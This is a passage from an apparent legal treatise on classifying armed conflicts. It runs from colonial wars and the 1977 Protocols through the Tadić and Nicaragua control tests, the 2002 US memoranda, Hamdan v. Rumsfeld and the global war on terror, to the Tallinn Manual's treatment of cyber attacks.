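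France allowed ICRC delegates, who relied on Common Article 3, to visit detainees from 1955 onwards and speak to them without witnesses. In January 1960 *Le Monde* published extracts from one of their reports, which described torture.

France's denial that it was fighting a war does not by itself explain the torture, because French law also prohibited torture. Admitting a non-international armed conflict would not have saved the men who were guillotined either, since Common Article 3 allows executions after a proper trial. But the army was using methods of war, such as the forbidden zones, that no police force could lawfully have used, while the government refused to accept that it was fighting a war. This fits the clearest sign of classification gaming, which is claiming a category's permissions while refusing its duties. The French parliament did not adopt the term "Algerian War" in law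 until 1999.

The FLN wanted the full Geneva Conventions to apply. Its provisional government filed documents to join them in 1960, and France objected that it was not a state. France had a strong case under the law at the time. After independence, Algeria and other former colonies set out to change it.

### The Protocols of 1977

A diplomatic conference met in Geneva from 1974 to 1977 to update the Conventions. It produced Additional Protocol I for international conflicts and Additional Protocol II for internal ones.

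Article 1(4) of Protocol I moved some wars from the internal category to the international one. It covers peoples fighting "colonial domination", "alien occupation" or "racist régimes" in the exercise of their right to self-determination. Under Article 96(3), the movement must send a declaration to Switzerland, which keeps the treaty. The Conventions and the Protocol then bind both sides if the state has joined the Protocol. The movement's captured fighters become prisoners of war if they meet the conditions, and the movement must treat its own captives accordingly.

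Israel cast the only vote against Article 1(4) of Protocol I, while eleven states abstained. The main legal objection is that the article makes the law depend on why a group is fighting. Under the rest of IHL, both sides have the same duties whatever their cause, and neither can excuse itself by calling the other illegitimate. President Reagan refused to send the Protocol to the United States Senate in 1987, calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected to the politicised wording of Article 1(4) and to a separate rule that relaxed the duty of irregular fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians. Supporters could reply that a fighter who faces execution whatever he does has little reason to obey the laws of war.

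In practice the article has reclassified almost no conflicts. It binds only governments that have ratified the Protocol, and a government was unlikely to accept a rule that described it as a racist regime. South Africa joined only after apartheid had ended, and Israel has not joined. When Britain ratified in 1998, it reserved the right to decide whether a movement genuinely represented a people. Switzerland first accepted a declaration in 2015, from the Polisario Front, which opposes Moroccan rule in Western Sahara.

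Protocol II adds to Common Article 3. Among other things, it prohibits attacks on civilians, the starvation of civilians as a method of combat, and most forced displacement. But it applies to fewer conflicts. The ICRC derives five conditions from Article 1:

1. The fighting already meets the ordinary test for a NIAC.
2. It takes place on the territory of a state that has joined the Protocol.
3. That state's own armed forces are one of the parties.
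4. The armed group has a responsible command.
5. The group controls enough territory to carry out sustained military operations and to apply the Protocol.

The ICRC's 1987 commentary defends the last two conditions as realistic, because a group without a command or territory could hardly run detention facilities to the Protocol's standards. The objection is that civilians need protection from bombardment long before the rebels can govern a district. The Protocol also leaves out wars between armed groups, which may kill as many people as a war against the government. Because it refers to a state's forces on that state's own territory, many lawyers think it does not cover an army fighting rebels abroad.

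The threshold was high partly for political reasons. Many newly independent governments had supported the article on liberation wars, but the remaining internal wars were rebellions against governments like their own. These governments feared that detailed rules would give rebels standing and foreigners an excuse to intervene, and delegates cut the draft heavily in the last weeks of the conference.

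A government can therefore accept that a conflict exists and still argue that Protocol II does not apply, usually by disputing how much territory the rebels hold. National courts have occasionally disagreed with their governments. In July 1995 Russia's Constitutional Court held that Protocol II bound both sides in Chechnya and criticised the failure to incorporate it into Russian law. The ruling had little visible effect on how the army fought.

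### Arguing down the Tadić test

Tadić had claimed in 1995 that there was no armed conflict in Prijedor, the district where his alleged crimes took place. The appeal judges rejected this, holding that IHL applies throughout the territory a party controls, even where there is no fighting. They also gave the definition most courts now use. An armed conflict exists when states resort to force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups, or between such groups.

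Later judges developed the tests of intensity and organisation from the second half of this definition. The table lists the main indicators from the ICRC and adds an argument a government could make against each one, with a possible answer.

| Indicator | How a government can argue it down | What can be said in reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensity:** number and length of clashes | Each raid was a separate police matter. | Raids against the same group form a pattern, and violence by one side counts even if the other never fires back. |
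| Weapons and forces used | The army was only supporting the police. | Artillery and air strikes are not police methods. |
| Deaths, damage and flight of civilians | The figures are rebel propaganda, or criminals did the killing. | Hospital records, satellite images and refugee counts offer a check. |
| Attention from the Security Council | The Council has never discussed the matter. | An ally with a veto may have prevented it from acting. |
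| **Organisation:** command and discipline | These are gangs whose leaders cannot control them. | Coordinated attacks in several places suggest a working command. |
| Headquarters and territory | The army can enter the area whenever it likes. | It matters whether the army does so, and at what cost. |
| Supply of weapons, recruits and training | Smugglers or a foreign state provide everything. | A group needs some organisation to use the supplies, and foreign help may make the conflict international. |
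| Ability to negotiate as one body | No agreement with the group exists. | The government may have refused to talk. |

Because no single indicator is necessary, a government cannot keep a conflict from meeting the test merely by refusing to negotiate. The ICRC also allows evidence on one test to fill gaps in the other. If outsiders do not know how a group is run, long and frequent battles suggest that it can plan operations and obtain weapons.

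In the 2005 *Limaj* case, on crimes in Kosovo, ICTY judges ruled that the existence of a conflict does not depend on the parties' motives either. A government therefore gains nothing in law by calling its opponents terrorists or bandits, though the description may persuade its own public.

The test is weak because it sets no numerical thresholds. Two honest lawyers can disagree about the same three weeks of fighting, and a government that wants to delay can exploit the uncertainty while it lasts. Bohrer and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because every emergency is different and no definition can mark its exact limits. They cite George Wilson, who observed in 1900 that there are "many grades of conflict" between a full war and a struggle among individuals. This is a good reason to be cautious about accusing a government of bad faith in the first weeks, but a weaker one if the government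 still sees only police incidents after a year of air strikes.

### Rebels who fight for another state

A conflict that looks internal is legally international if the rebels are fighting on behalf of a foreign state. Classifying the rebels as independent benefits that state, because it is then not legally a party to the war. Lawyers disagree about how much control the state must have over the rebels for the conflict to count as international.

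In *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986, Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, to hold the United States responsible for abuses of civilians by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras and had helped to plan their operations. The Court refused because it required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place, and even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough. It did hold the United States responsible for the acts of a group of Latin American agents whom the CIA had paid, instructed and supervised in specific tasks such as mining ports.

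In 1997 the trial judges in *Tadić* classified the war in Bosnia using the test from *Nicaragua*, a case about responsibility. In early 1992 the Yugoslav army had about 100,000 troops in Bosnia under Belgrade's command. On 15 May the Security Council demanded that the army stop interfering. Belgrade transferred Bosnian Serb soldiers into Bosnia, withdrew most of the others, and announced on 19 May that its army had left. The units that stayed became the army of Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state. On 24 May one of them, a corps with a new name but the same commander, attacked the town of Kozarac.

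The majority of the trial judges found no proof that Belgrade had overridden the corps commander with its own orders. They therefore treated the conflict after 19 May as internal and acquitted Tadić of grave breaches. Judge Gabrielle Kirk McDonald dissented, calling the creation of the new army "a legal fiction". The army had the same weapons, officers, suppliers and aims as before, and Belgrade still paid its officers.

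The appeal judges agreed with her. For an organised military group, the ICTY (1999) required only "overall control", meaning that the state must finance and equip the group and help to coordinate or plan its military activity, but need not order each operation. On the same facts, the judges found that the war had remained international and convicted Tadić on six counts of grave breaches.

The judges also had to address nationality, since Tadić and his victims were arguably all citizens of Bosnia. They held that the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia, a state to which the victims owed no allegiance and which gave them no diplomatic protection. The victims were therefore protected persons even if they technically shared a nationality with the people holding them. This reading stretches the text of the Fourth Convention, but a strict one would have let governments deny protection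 through their citizenship laws.

The new test distinguishes armies from individuals. If a state hires one man to blow up a power station, a court needs proof that the state instructed him, because he may have acted on his own. Soldiers in an organised force follow their commanders, so a state that helps to direct the force does not need to instruct each soldier. In Bosnia the two armies also had the same goals, and the appeal judges thought it unlikely that Belgrade would ever have had to overrule a local commander.

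The precedents they cited are less convincing than this argument. In one, an arbitral tribunal held Iran responsible for revolutionary guards who were policing inside Iran. In another, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for the authorities in northern Cyprus, where Turkey had many troops. Neither case involved a foreign state that worked through a rebel army while claiming to have withdrawn. A German court's 1997 judgment on crimes in Bosnia was much closer to that situation, but it arose from the same war.

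The appeal judges were certain that Belgrade had meant to hide its role. They warned that judges who accept such arrangements at face value invite others to escape responsibility through "a superficial restructuring" of their forces. The former Yugoslav defence secretary Veljko Kadijević had largely confirmed their view in a 1993 book, writing that units of the Yugoslav army formed the backbone of the Bosnian Serb army. Belgrade probably wanted mainly to satisfy the Security Council rather than to avoid the Geneva Conventions. But if the trial judgment had stood, the renaming would also have removed the victims' status as protected persons within five days.

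### The International Court's reply

The International Court of Justice considered both tests in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), its judgment on Bosnia's claim against Serbia. Morgan-Foster and Savoie note in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* (2007) that no state had sued another under the Genocide Convention before Bosnia did.

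The Court found that members of the Bosnian Serb army had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, where they killed more than 7,000 Muslim men. It also found that Serbia had given Republika Srpska considerable military and financial support. But it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges this grave, including evidence that the killers' acts were legally attributable to Serbia. Applying the effective-control test, it held that Serbia had not committed the genocide but had failed to prevent it.

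The Court rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility for two reasons. The ICTY tried individuals and did not have to rule on when states are responsible. The test would also make states answer for acts too loosely connected to anything their own officials had done. The Court said that overall control might well be suitable for classifying conflicts, but left the point open. It saw no contradiction in using different tests for the two questions. The ICRC cites the judgment as accepting overall control for classification, which goes further than the Court did.

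Antonio Cassese, one of the judges in the 1999 Tadić appeal, criticised the ICJ's ruling in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (2007). The appeal judges had already rejected separate tests for classifying a conflict and for holding a state responsible. They reasoned that IHL has no rules of its own on when a group acts for a state, so courts must borrow them from the general law of responsibility, and the answer should be the same for both questions. The ICJ's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, objected in a dissenting opinion that effective control is unsuitable when a state and an armed group share a criminal purpose, since the group then needs no orders from the state.

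### One set of facts under both tests

Suppose state A pays and arms a rebel army in neighbouring state B. Officers from A meet the rebel commanders every month to plan the campaign but leave individual operations to the rebels. The rebels capture a village and shoot twenty of its inhabitants. Nobody in A ordered the shooting or knew of it beforehand.

| | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
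| Do the rebels act for A? | No. A did not direct the operation in which they shot the villagers. | Yes. A finances and equips an organised force and helps to plan its campaign. |
| What kind of conflict is it? | A NIAC between B and the rebels. | An IAC between A and B. |
| What may B do with a captured rebel? | Try him for rebellion. | Hold him as a prisoner of war if he meets the Third Convention's conditions, though states dispute this for their own citizens. |
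| What is the law on the shooting? | It violates Common Article 3 and is a war crime. | It is also a grave breach if the villagers count as protected persons, so every state must pursue the killers. |
| Is A responsible for the shooting? | No, though arming the rebels broke other rules. | Yes, on the reasoning of the 1999 judgment. |

If A supplied only money and weapons, the rebels would not be acting on its behalf under either test. Under the overall control test, the monthly planning meetings change that result, so a careful sponsor will avoid keeping minutes of them. Under the 1999 judgment, proving control takes stronger evidence when the sponsor is operating outside its own territory, as A is here, but may be easier when the sponsor is a neighbouring state that wants to annex the land.

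After 2007 a lawyer can use the right-hand column for every row except the last. A would then be a party to an international war, but the shooting would not count as its own act. This is logically defensible, because classification concerns A's role in the whole campaign, while responsibility for the shooting concerns its role that night. But the villagers' families would have no claim against A for the killings unless they could show that A directed the operation. The same problem arose over Russia's role in eastern Ukraine after 2014.

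If the rebels start governing the territory they have taken, the ICRC would treat A as an occupying power because it has overall control of the rebels. A would then be responsible for providing the inhabitants with food and maintaining public order, even if none of its own soldiers had crossed the border.

B also has mixed interests. It wants to blame A for the war, but if the rebels are A's agents, B may have to hold them as prisoners of war instead of hanging them. A's denials can help B by weakening the rebels' claim to prisoner-of-war status, because the Third Convention requires irregular fighters to belong to a party to the conflict. In 1969 an Israeli military court denied that status to captured members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, partly because no government at war with Israel accepted responsibility for them.

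## The war on terror and the fighters placed outside both categories

Before 2001, governments that wanted to avoid international humanitarian law (IHL) generally denied that an armed conflict existed or argued that it was the less regulated kind. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the American government instead declared that it was at war. Its lawyers then argued that the war fell outside both Common Article 2, on conflicts between states, and Common Article 3, on conflicts "not of an international character".

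### The argument about al-Qaeda

*Application of Treaties and Laws to al Qaeda and Taliban Detainees* (2002) gives the fullest statement of this position. It is an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, a Justice Department office whose legal advice the President and federal agencies normally treat as binding. Jay Bybee, the head of the office, sent it to the White House and the Pentagon on 22 January, eleven days after the first prisoners reached the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. The advice also affected criminal liability, because the War Crimes Act of 1996 made it a crime under American law to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions or any violation of Common Article 3.

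The reasoning on al-Qaeda had four steps:

1. Only states can join the Conventions. Al-Qaeda is not a state, so Common Article 2 does not cover a war with it.
2. The Third Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to some irregular fighters, but only in a conflict that Common Article 2 already covers. Al-Qaeda's members would fail the conditions anyway, because they wore no insignia, hid their weapons and attacked civilians.
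3. Common Article 3 covers civil wars, such as those in Spain and China that the drafters of 1949 had in mind. Al-Qaeda operated in many countries and had attacked the United States from abroad, so the conflict had an international character.
4. Customary international law does not fill the gap, because it is not federal law and does not bind the President.

The United States still maintained that it was at war. President Bush had already set up military commissions to try foreigners for violating the laws of war, and in November 2002 a CIA drone killed six men in a car in Yemen, far from the fighting in Afghanistan. Bohrer and colleagues describe the American position as a new kind of international humanitarian law, made up only of the rules that let states kill, capture and detain enemy fighters.

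The lawyers also treated the laws of war as optional for the American side. They argued that customary law did not bind the President, but that he could have Taliban fighters prosecuted under it if, for example, they tortured an American prisoner. He could hold American troops to the same standards, but only as a matter of policy. A draft from the U.S. Department of Justice (2001) had likewise covered both the conduct of al-Qaeda and the Taliban and American soldiers' treatment of prisoners.

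The third step had more support than its critics usually admit. *Politics by Other Means* (Shereshevsky, 2016) rejects the result as a legal black hole, but finds that, on the most convincing reading of the text and drafting records, neither article covers a cross-border war between a state and an armed group. At the 1949 conference, the American delegate, Leland Harrison, spoke of conflicts "within the territory of a state party" and of a government's right to put down rebellion.

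But the office acknowledged that the Yugoslavia tribunal in *Tadić* appeared to read Common Article 3 as covering every armed conflict not fought between states, and that the International Court of Justice had probably done the same in *Nicaragua*. It answered that the International Court had not examined the article's wording and did not bind the United States. It also argued that states had drafted the 1977 Protocols because Common Article 3 did not cover new kinds of war. Protocol II, however, applies only when a state's own forces are fighting on its own territory, so it is poor evidence of how states meant to deal with a group like al-Qaeda.

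### The Taliban as "unlawful combatants"

The Taliban were harder to exclude because Afghanistan had joined the Geneva Conventions in 1956 and the Taliban controlled most of the country in 2001. The Office of Legal Counsel offered the President several arguments for doing so.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that President Bush could declare Afghanistan a failed state and suspend the Third Geneva Convention towards it. The office admitted that whether international law allowed this was a "close question". States have promised to respect the Conventions "in all circumstances", and the general law of treaties does not let a state suspend humanitarian protections because the other side has broken the treaty. The office argued that the Conventions do not expressly forbid suspension, and that without it a state would have few remedies against an enemy that violated them.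 This is unconvincing, because the Conventions do not let a state withdraw during a conflict, and it is hard to see why the drafters would have barred withdrawal but allowed a suspension that had the same effect on prisoners.

Alternatively, the President could accept that the Convention applied and find that every Taliban fighter failed its conditions for prisoner-of-war status. Article 5 requires a tribunal if "any doubt" arises about a captive's status, but it does not specify whose doubt counts. The Office of Legal Counsel used this omission to argue that a finding by the President would remove the doubt as a matter of American law, making tribunals unnecessary. It conceded that it did not yet have the facts to support such a finding. A later opinion, *Status of Taliban Forces Under the Third Geneva Convention*, drew on Defense Department information that described the Taliban militia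 as many armed groups fighting for tribal, local or personal interests, often with al-Qaeda at their core.

On 7 February 2002 Bush chose the second argument but reserved the right to use the first. The White House's *Humane Treatment of Taliban and al Qaeda Detainees* (2002) records his decisions, which left the two groups in these positions:

| | Al-Qaeda | Taliban |
|---|---|---|
| Do the rules for wars between states apply? | No. Al-Qaeda is not a party to the Conventions. | Yes. |
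| Are captives prisoners of war? | No. The Convention does not apply to them. | No. They are "unlawful combatants". |
| Does Common Article 3 protect them? | No. The conflict is "international in scope". | No, for the same reason. |
| May the United States kill and detain them as in war? | Yes. | Yes. |

The term "unlawful combatants" does not appear in the Geneva Conventions, but the Supreme Court had used it in 1942 for German saboteurs who landed in the United States and put on civilian clothes. In an international armed conflict, a fighter who does not qualify for prisoner-of-war status can be tried merely for fighting. The ICRC still considers him a civilian, whom the Fourth Convention protects if he meets its nationality conditions. That Convention lets a state detain a dangerous civilian but requires it to review the detention. The United States therefore did not need a new category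 to hold such fighters.

Bush ordered the armed forces, as a matter of policy, to treat all detainees humanely and to follow the principles of the Third Convention "to the extent appropriate and consistent with military necessity". The order did not extend to the CIA, which soon began holding detainees in secret prisons abroad.

### What officials expected from the label

William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, objected to the draft opinion on 11 January 2002. He wrote that only "the utmost confidence in our legal arguments" could justify departing from fifty years of American compliance with the Conventions, and he called the draft's conclusions "actually incorrect as well as incomplete" (Taft, 2002). The final opinion responded that American forces had sometimes followed the Third Convention as a policy without accepting a legal duty to do so, as in Panama in 1989. Secretary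 of State Colin Powell wanted the government to deny prisoner-of-war status only after an individual hearing before a military board, according to Dawn's *Powell seeks POW status for Al Qaeda men* (2002), which relied on an American newspaper's account of a leaked memo.

Alberto Gonzales, the President's counsel, disagreed in a draft memorandum of 25 January. In a passage published by Crimes of War, a project of journalists and lawyers, he wrote that the new kind of war "renders obsolete Geneva's strict limitations on questioning". He also listed an advantage of not applying the Third Convention: "Substantially reduces the threat of domestic criminal prosecution under the War Crimes Act". The next day, Bybee (2002), in *Memorandum From Alberto Gonzales to the President*, suggested that Gonzales instead write "Substantially reduces the misapplication of the War Crimes Act".

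Officials recorded that the label would loosen the limits on interrogation and make prosecution less likely, while the government kept the powers of a state at war. This is strong evidence of classification gaming, comparable to the Japanese army's records from the 1930s.

Some evidence suggests that the classification was not meant to allow worse treatment. The Pentagon news story *Geneva Convention Applies to Taliban, not Al Qaeda* (2002) reported that Bush's decision would not materially change how the United States treated detainees, and the Office of Legal Counsel understood that conditions at Guantánamo already met Common Article 3. But a government that intended to keep meeting that standard had little reason to reject it, and in August 2002 the same office approved waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, for a CIA prisoner.

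### *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*

Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni, had been Osama bin Laden's driver. An Afghan militia captured him in November 2001 and handed him to American forces, who took him to Guantánamo. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy before a military commission, whose rules allowed it to keep him out of parts of his trial and to use evidence he could not see. He argued that this violated American military law and the Geneva Conventions.

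The Supreme Court ruled for Hamdan by five votes to three in June 2006. The dispute over Common Article 3 was about the meaning of "international", which the government took to be "crossing borders" and the majority took to be "between nations". On the majority's reading, Common Article 2 covers conflicts between states, and Common Article 3 covers any other conflict on the territory of a state party, even if the fighting crosses borders.

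Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, inferred that the article was not limited to civil wars and colonial conflicts because a reference to them in the early draft had been removed. This inference is less persuasive than his argument from the text, since many governments in 1949 wanted a narrower article. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that the President's reading was plausible and that the Court should have deferred to it.

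Common Article 3 forbids sentencing anyone without a trial before "a regularly constituted court". The majority held that the commission did not qualify, because the government had shown no practical need to depart from the rules of ordinary courts-martial.

Because the Court found that Common Article 3 applied at the very least, it did not decide whether the rest of the Third Convention did, or whether Hamdan was a prisoner of war. It did not rule on the government's power to detain him until the fighting ended, because he had not disputed it. It also did not test whether the violence between the United States and al-Qaeda was intense enough, or al-Qaeda organised enough, for a non-international armed conflict (NIAC) under *Tadić*. Hamdan was captured in Afghanistan, so the Court had no reason to decide whether the same conflict extended to countries without fighting.

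In July 2006, after the Supreme Court's ruling in Hamdan v. Rumsfeld, the Pentagon told its forces that Common Article 3 applied to all the detainees they held. The ruling also increased the legal risk to interrogators, because the War Crimes Act still made every violation of the article a crime. That September, Congress passed the Military Commissions Act, which limited the crime to a list of serious violations, backdated the change to 1997, and barred detainees from relying on the Geneva Conventions in lawsuits against the United States. The act also took away their right to challenge their detention in federal court, but the Supreme Court restored that right in 2008.

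In January 2009, President Obama made Common Article 3 the minimum standard for all detainees, including those held by the CIA. The opinion of 22 January 2002 was "partially rescinded" in 2009, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The OLC's Opinions*. But the government did not give up the powers of war. Bohrer and colleagues note that it came to treat the law of non-international armed conflicts, with some adaptations, as governing its conflict with al-Qaeda.

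### One conflict in many countries

Under Obama, the government described its fight against al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces" as a single armed conflict. His counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, said in 2011 that the authority to use force was not limited to "hot" battlefields such as Afghanistan. The Pentagon's general counsel, Jeh Johnson, defined an associated force in 2012 as an organised armed group that had entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda and was an enemy of the United States or its coalition partners. By the end of 2016 American forces were carrying out strikes or raids in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

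One objection concerns geography. Suppose an al-Qaeda planner rents a flat in a city where there is no fighting. If the conflict with al-Qaeda extends there, IHL permits the United States to kill him without warning, and the deaths of his neighbours are lawful if they are not excessive compared with the military advantage. The ICRC thinks that law-enforcement rules apply instead in a country that is not involved in the conflict, unless the fighting there becomes an armed conflict too, so the authorities must arrest him if they can.

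Defenders of the American position reply that a fighter should not gain immunity by crossing a border, and that IHL applies to the parties to a conflict wherever they are. *Tadić* gives this view some support, because the judges applied IHL well away from the front line, but they were considering territory the warring parties controlled. The ICRC has the better argument for a city with a working police force, because the neighbours have no connection to the war and police may still shoot the planner if that is strictly necessary to save lives. The American argument is stronger where police cannot reach.

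In 2013 President Obama adopted stricter rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and commanders needed near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. In practice the rules brought strikes closer to law-enforcement standards. But the government treated them as policy, so a later president could relax them without changing the government's view of the law. President Trump did so in 2017.

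The other objection is to adding groups together. *Counterterrorism and the risk of over-classification of situations of violence* criticises the idea of associated forces because it lets a government treat a new group as a party to an existing war without checking that the group meets the ordinary tests. The article argues that an armed group must at least be able to carry out a continuing series of attacks and hold its members accountable. Many terrorist networks would fail this test because their leaders may give general guidance rather than orders, their cells may be far apart, and the leaders may not know who all the members are.

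The article also criticises the Yugoslavia tribunal for accepting the Kosovo Liberation Army as an organised party even though the judges had found its military organisation at village level "mainly spontaneous and rudimentary". It argues that, although Kosovo may well have been an armed conflict, the tribunal's method sets too low a standard for other cases.

Supporters of a looser test worry more about the attacks themselves. The article quotes Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, who argue that the scale of major terrorist attacks makes war a better model than policing for regulating drones. It also quotes Peter Margulies, who thinks human rights law gives terrorists more room to act with impunity. But scale does not settle the matter, because a loose network can commit a very large attack without the organisation needed to fight a war or apply its rules.

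The article gives the 2011 killing of the al-Qaeda cleric Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen as an example of over-classification. The example is debatable because Yemen's government was fighting al-Qaeda's local branch for control of southern towns that year. The United States could have claimed to be joining that non-international armed conflict (NIAC) rather than relying on a worldwide one. The claim of a worldwide NIAC matters most in countries where no such conflict already exists. In 2025 the US government went further and claimed a NIAC with drug cartels.

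### International, non-international or both

*Hamdan* settled the question for American courts, but lawyers elsewhere still disagree about how to classify a state's war with an armed group in another country. Most humanitarian lawyers call it a non-international armed conflict (NIAC). They read the phrase "in the territory of one of the High Contracting Parties" as requiring only that the fighting take place in a state that has joined the Conventions, as every state now has.

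Noam Lubell, a specialist in force against non-state groups, adds the practical argument that many armed groups could not comply with the rules for IACs, and that states would not give captured members immunity from prosecution. Shereshevsky accepts this for weak and disorganised groups but not for Hamas or Hezbollah, which he considers organised enough to follow most of those rules.

Israel's Supreme Court took the opposite view in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It held that a conflict that crosses a state's borders is international, relying partly on Antonio Cassese's opinion that any armed conflict in occupied territory is international. The court still treated Palestinian fighters as civilians who lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, not as combatants entitled to prisoner-of-war status. It required the army to arrest them instead of killing them where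 feasible. Classifying the conflict as international therefore did not give the army the wider permission to kill that critics might expect.

Dapo Akande, an international lawyer, gives a different reason for finding an IAC. He argues that a state that bombs an armed group on foreign territory without the local government's consent is using force against that country, because the bombs endanger its people and property. He also rejects the view of the ICRC and RULAC that an IAC and a NIAC exist side by side. He thinks the two cannot be separated, because every strike on the group also affects the country it operates from.

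That is a problem for the law on a single air strike, but a less serious one for captives and residents. An army can apply Common Article 3 to a captured fighter and the Fourth Convention to the people of a village it occupies. Customary law has also made most targeting rules the same in both kinds of conflict, so the choice between them will often not affect whether the strike is lawful.

A smaller group of writers would recognise a separate category for these wars. Roy Schöndorf argues that the core principles of IHL already apply to them as customary law, while Geoffrey Corn proposes a similar approach without claiming that existing custom requires it. Their position resembles the American argument of 2002, but both writers think the basic protections of IHL apply to wars in this category.

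Bohrer and colleagues question whether these wars are new. They quote writers from 1843, 1883 and 1977 who each believed that the line between war and peace had recently blurred. Cross-border fighting of this kind also has precedents. In 1916 the American army entered Mexico to pursue Pancho Villa after his men raided a town in New Mexico, and it stayed for nearly a year.

Bohrer and colleagues blame two camps for turning ordinary uncertainty into a crisis. Hardline defenders of state power want fewer limits in war, while hardline human rights advocates want human rights law to take over much of the role of international humanitarian law (IHL). Bohrer and colleagues argue that both camps exaggerate how new these conflicts are to justify replacing the existing rules, and they would instead adapt existing IHL to each situation. That avoids a legal gap, but a government usually makes the first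 adaptation itself, and the memoranda of 2002 show how selective a government can be.

### Choosing a label for more protection

Shereshevsky argues that humanitarian organisations and lawyers have also chosen classifications for their consequences. In the 1990s they generally wanted the war in Bosnia to count as international, because more of IHL would then apply. After 2001 most of them classified wars with armed groups abroad as non-international, even though fewer treaty rules apply to such wars.

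He attributes the change to the growth of human rights law. The treaties on IACs expressly allow a state to intern enemy soldiers and some civilians. The treaties on NIACs contain few rules and no express power to detain, which leaves more room to argue that human rights law should limit killing and detention. He quotes Marko Milanovic, a human rights lawyer, who says he has never met anyone who believes human rights law applies everywhere in war but regrets it.

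If Shereshevsky is right, these lawyers are choosing a label partly for its results. Marco Sassòli, whom he quotes, defends the choice by arguing that the only alternative is a gap in protection, which states' concerns about sovereignty could not explain. The law of treaties allows this kind of reasoning, since lawyers must interpret a treaty's words in the light of its purpose. Shereshevsky answers that classifying these wars as international would also close the gap, so Sassòli's argument does not explain why humanitarian lawyers prefer to classify them as NIACs.

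Lawyers who favour a NIAC apply that view to every government and accept its drawbacks, including the loss of prisoner-of-war status for captured fighters. They gain no power to kill or detain anyone. The American officials in 2002 chose a classification for their own prisoners and expected it to protect themselves from prosecution, so only the officials were engaged in classification gaming. The lawyers' motives are still a good reason to check their reading of the text as carefully as a government's.

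Shereshevsky's stronger, practical objection is that *Hamdan* may have been a "Pyrrhic victory", because the United States is reluctant to apply human rights treaties to its conduct abroad. Once it accepted that its war with al-Qaeda was a NIAC, it had to follow only the more limited rules for such conflicts, without the human rights law that was supposed to supplement them.

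## The first cyber operations and the Tallinn Manuals, 2007 to 2017

The arguments in 2002 were about which armed groups and prisoners the Geneva Conventions covered. From 2007, lawyers also had to decide how the laws of war applied when one side used only computers and nobody fired a shot.

In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, the capital. Riots broke out, and for about three weeks hackers carried out denial-of-service operations, flooding the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers with so many requests that genuine users could not get through. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) concluded that this was not an armed conflict, because no firm evidence showed that a state had instructed the hackers and no state endorsed what they had done.

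In August 2008 hackers defaced or blocked Georgian websites while Russian troops were fighting in Georgia. The fighting was plainly an international armed conflict (IAC), so the question was which cyber operations belonged to it. The Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that international humanitarian law (IHL) governed these operations because they furthered the war, but disagreed about how close the link to the conflict must be in other cases. Some thought IHL covers anything a party does to its enemy by cyber means, even a trade ministry's theft of commercial secrets from an enemy company. Others thought it covers only operations that contribute to the military effort.

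In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers). It had physically damaged some centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant by interfering with the plant's control systems. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Stuxnet raised the question of whether code alone can start an armed conflict between states.

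### Who wrote the Manuals

The project began in 2009 at the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a military organisation in Tallinn that NATO accredits but does not fund. The centre invited about twenty lawyers, academics and technical experts to work out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the United States Naval War College, directed them. Most worked in NATO countries, and a few in Australia, Sweden and Switzerland. Observers from NATO, United States Cyber Command and the ICRC took part in the discussions but had no vote.

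The 2013 Manual contains 95 rules. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, kept the main rules on armed conflict under new numbers and added many on peacetime operations.

Neither Manual binds any state. The experts adopted a rule only if all of them agreed to it, and they recorded their disagreements in a commentary. Experts with opposite views could therefore accept the same wording, as they did on the most important questions.

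The Manuals became influential because few governments had said publicly how they applied IHL to cyber operations. To judge what states accepted, the experts regularly consulted the military manuals of Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, which some of the experts had helped to write. These sources are useful, but coming from four allies, they are limited evidence of what states in general believe.

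### What makes a cyber operation an attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", but sending code to a computer is not violent in itself. The 2013 Tallinn Manual therefore defines a cyber attack by its expected consequences. Under Rule 30, which became Rule 92 in 2017, it is an operation that the attacker can reasonably expect to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

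The Tallinn Manual had a good precedent in chemical and biological weapons for defining an attack by its effects. Poison gas doesn't strike its victims with physical force, yet everyone agrees that using it is an attack. The Protocol's other rules also refer to results, such as the loss of civilian life or damage to civilian objects. So if a hacker opens the gates of a dam and the water destroys a town, the operation is an attack, just as bombing the dam to cause the same flood would be, even though the dam's computers still work.

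The definition also closes some obvious loopholes. An operation that a firewall blocks is still an attack if it would otherwise have caused the required harm. An operation also counts if the victim mistakes the damage for a mechanical fault. The experts compared malware that waits for a signal to a landmine and treated planting it as an attack, though some thought the attack begins only when the malware activates. The definition excludes spying, propaganda and trivial damage.

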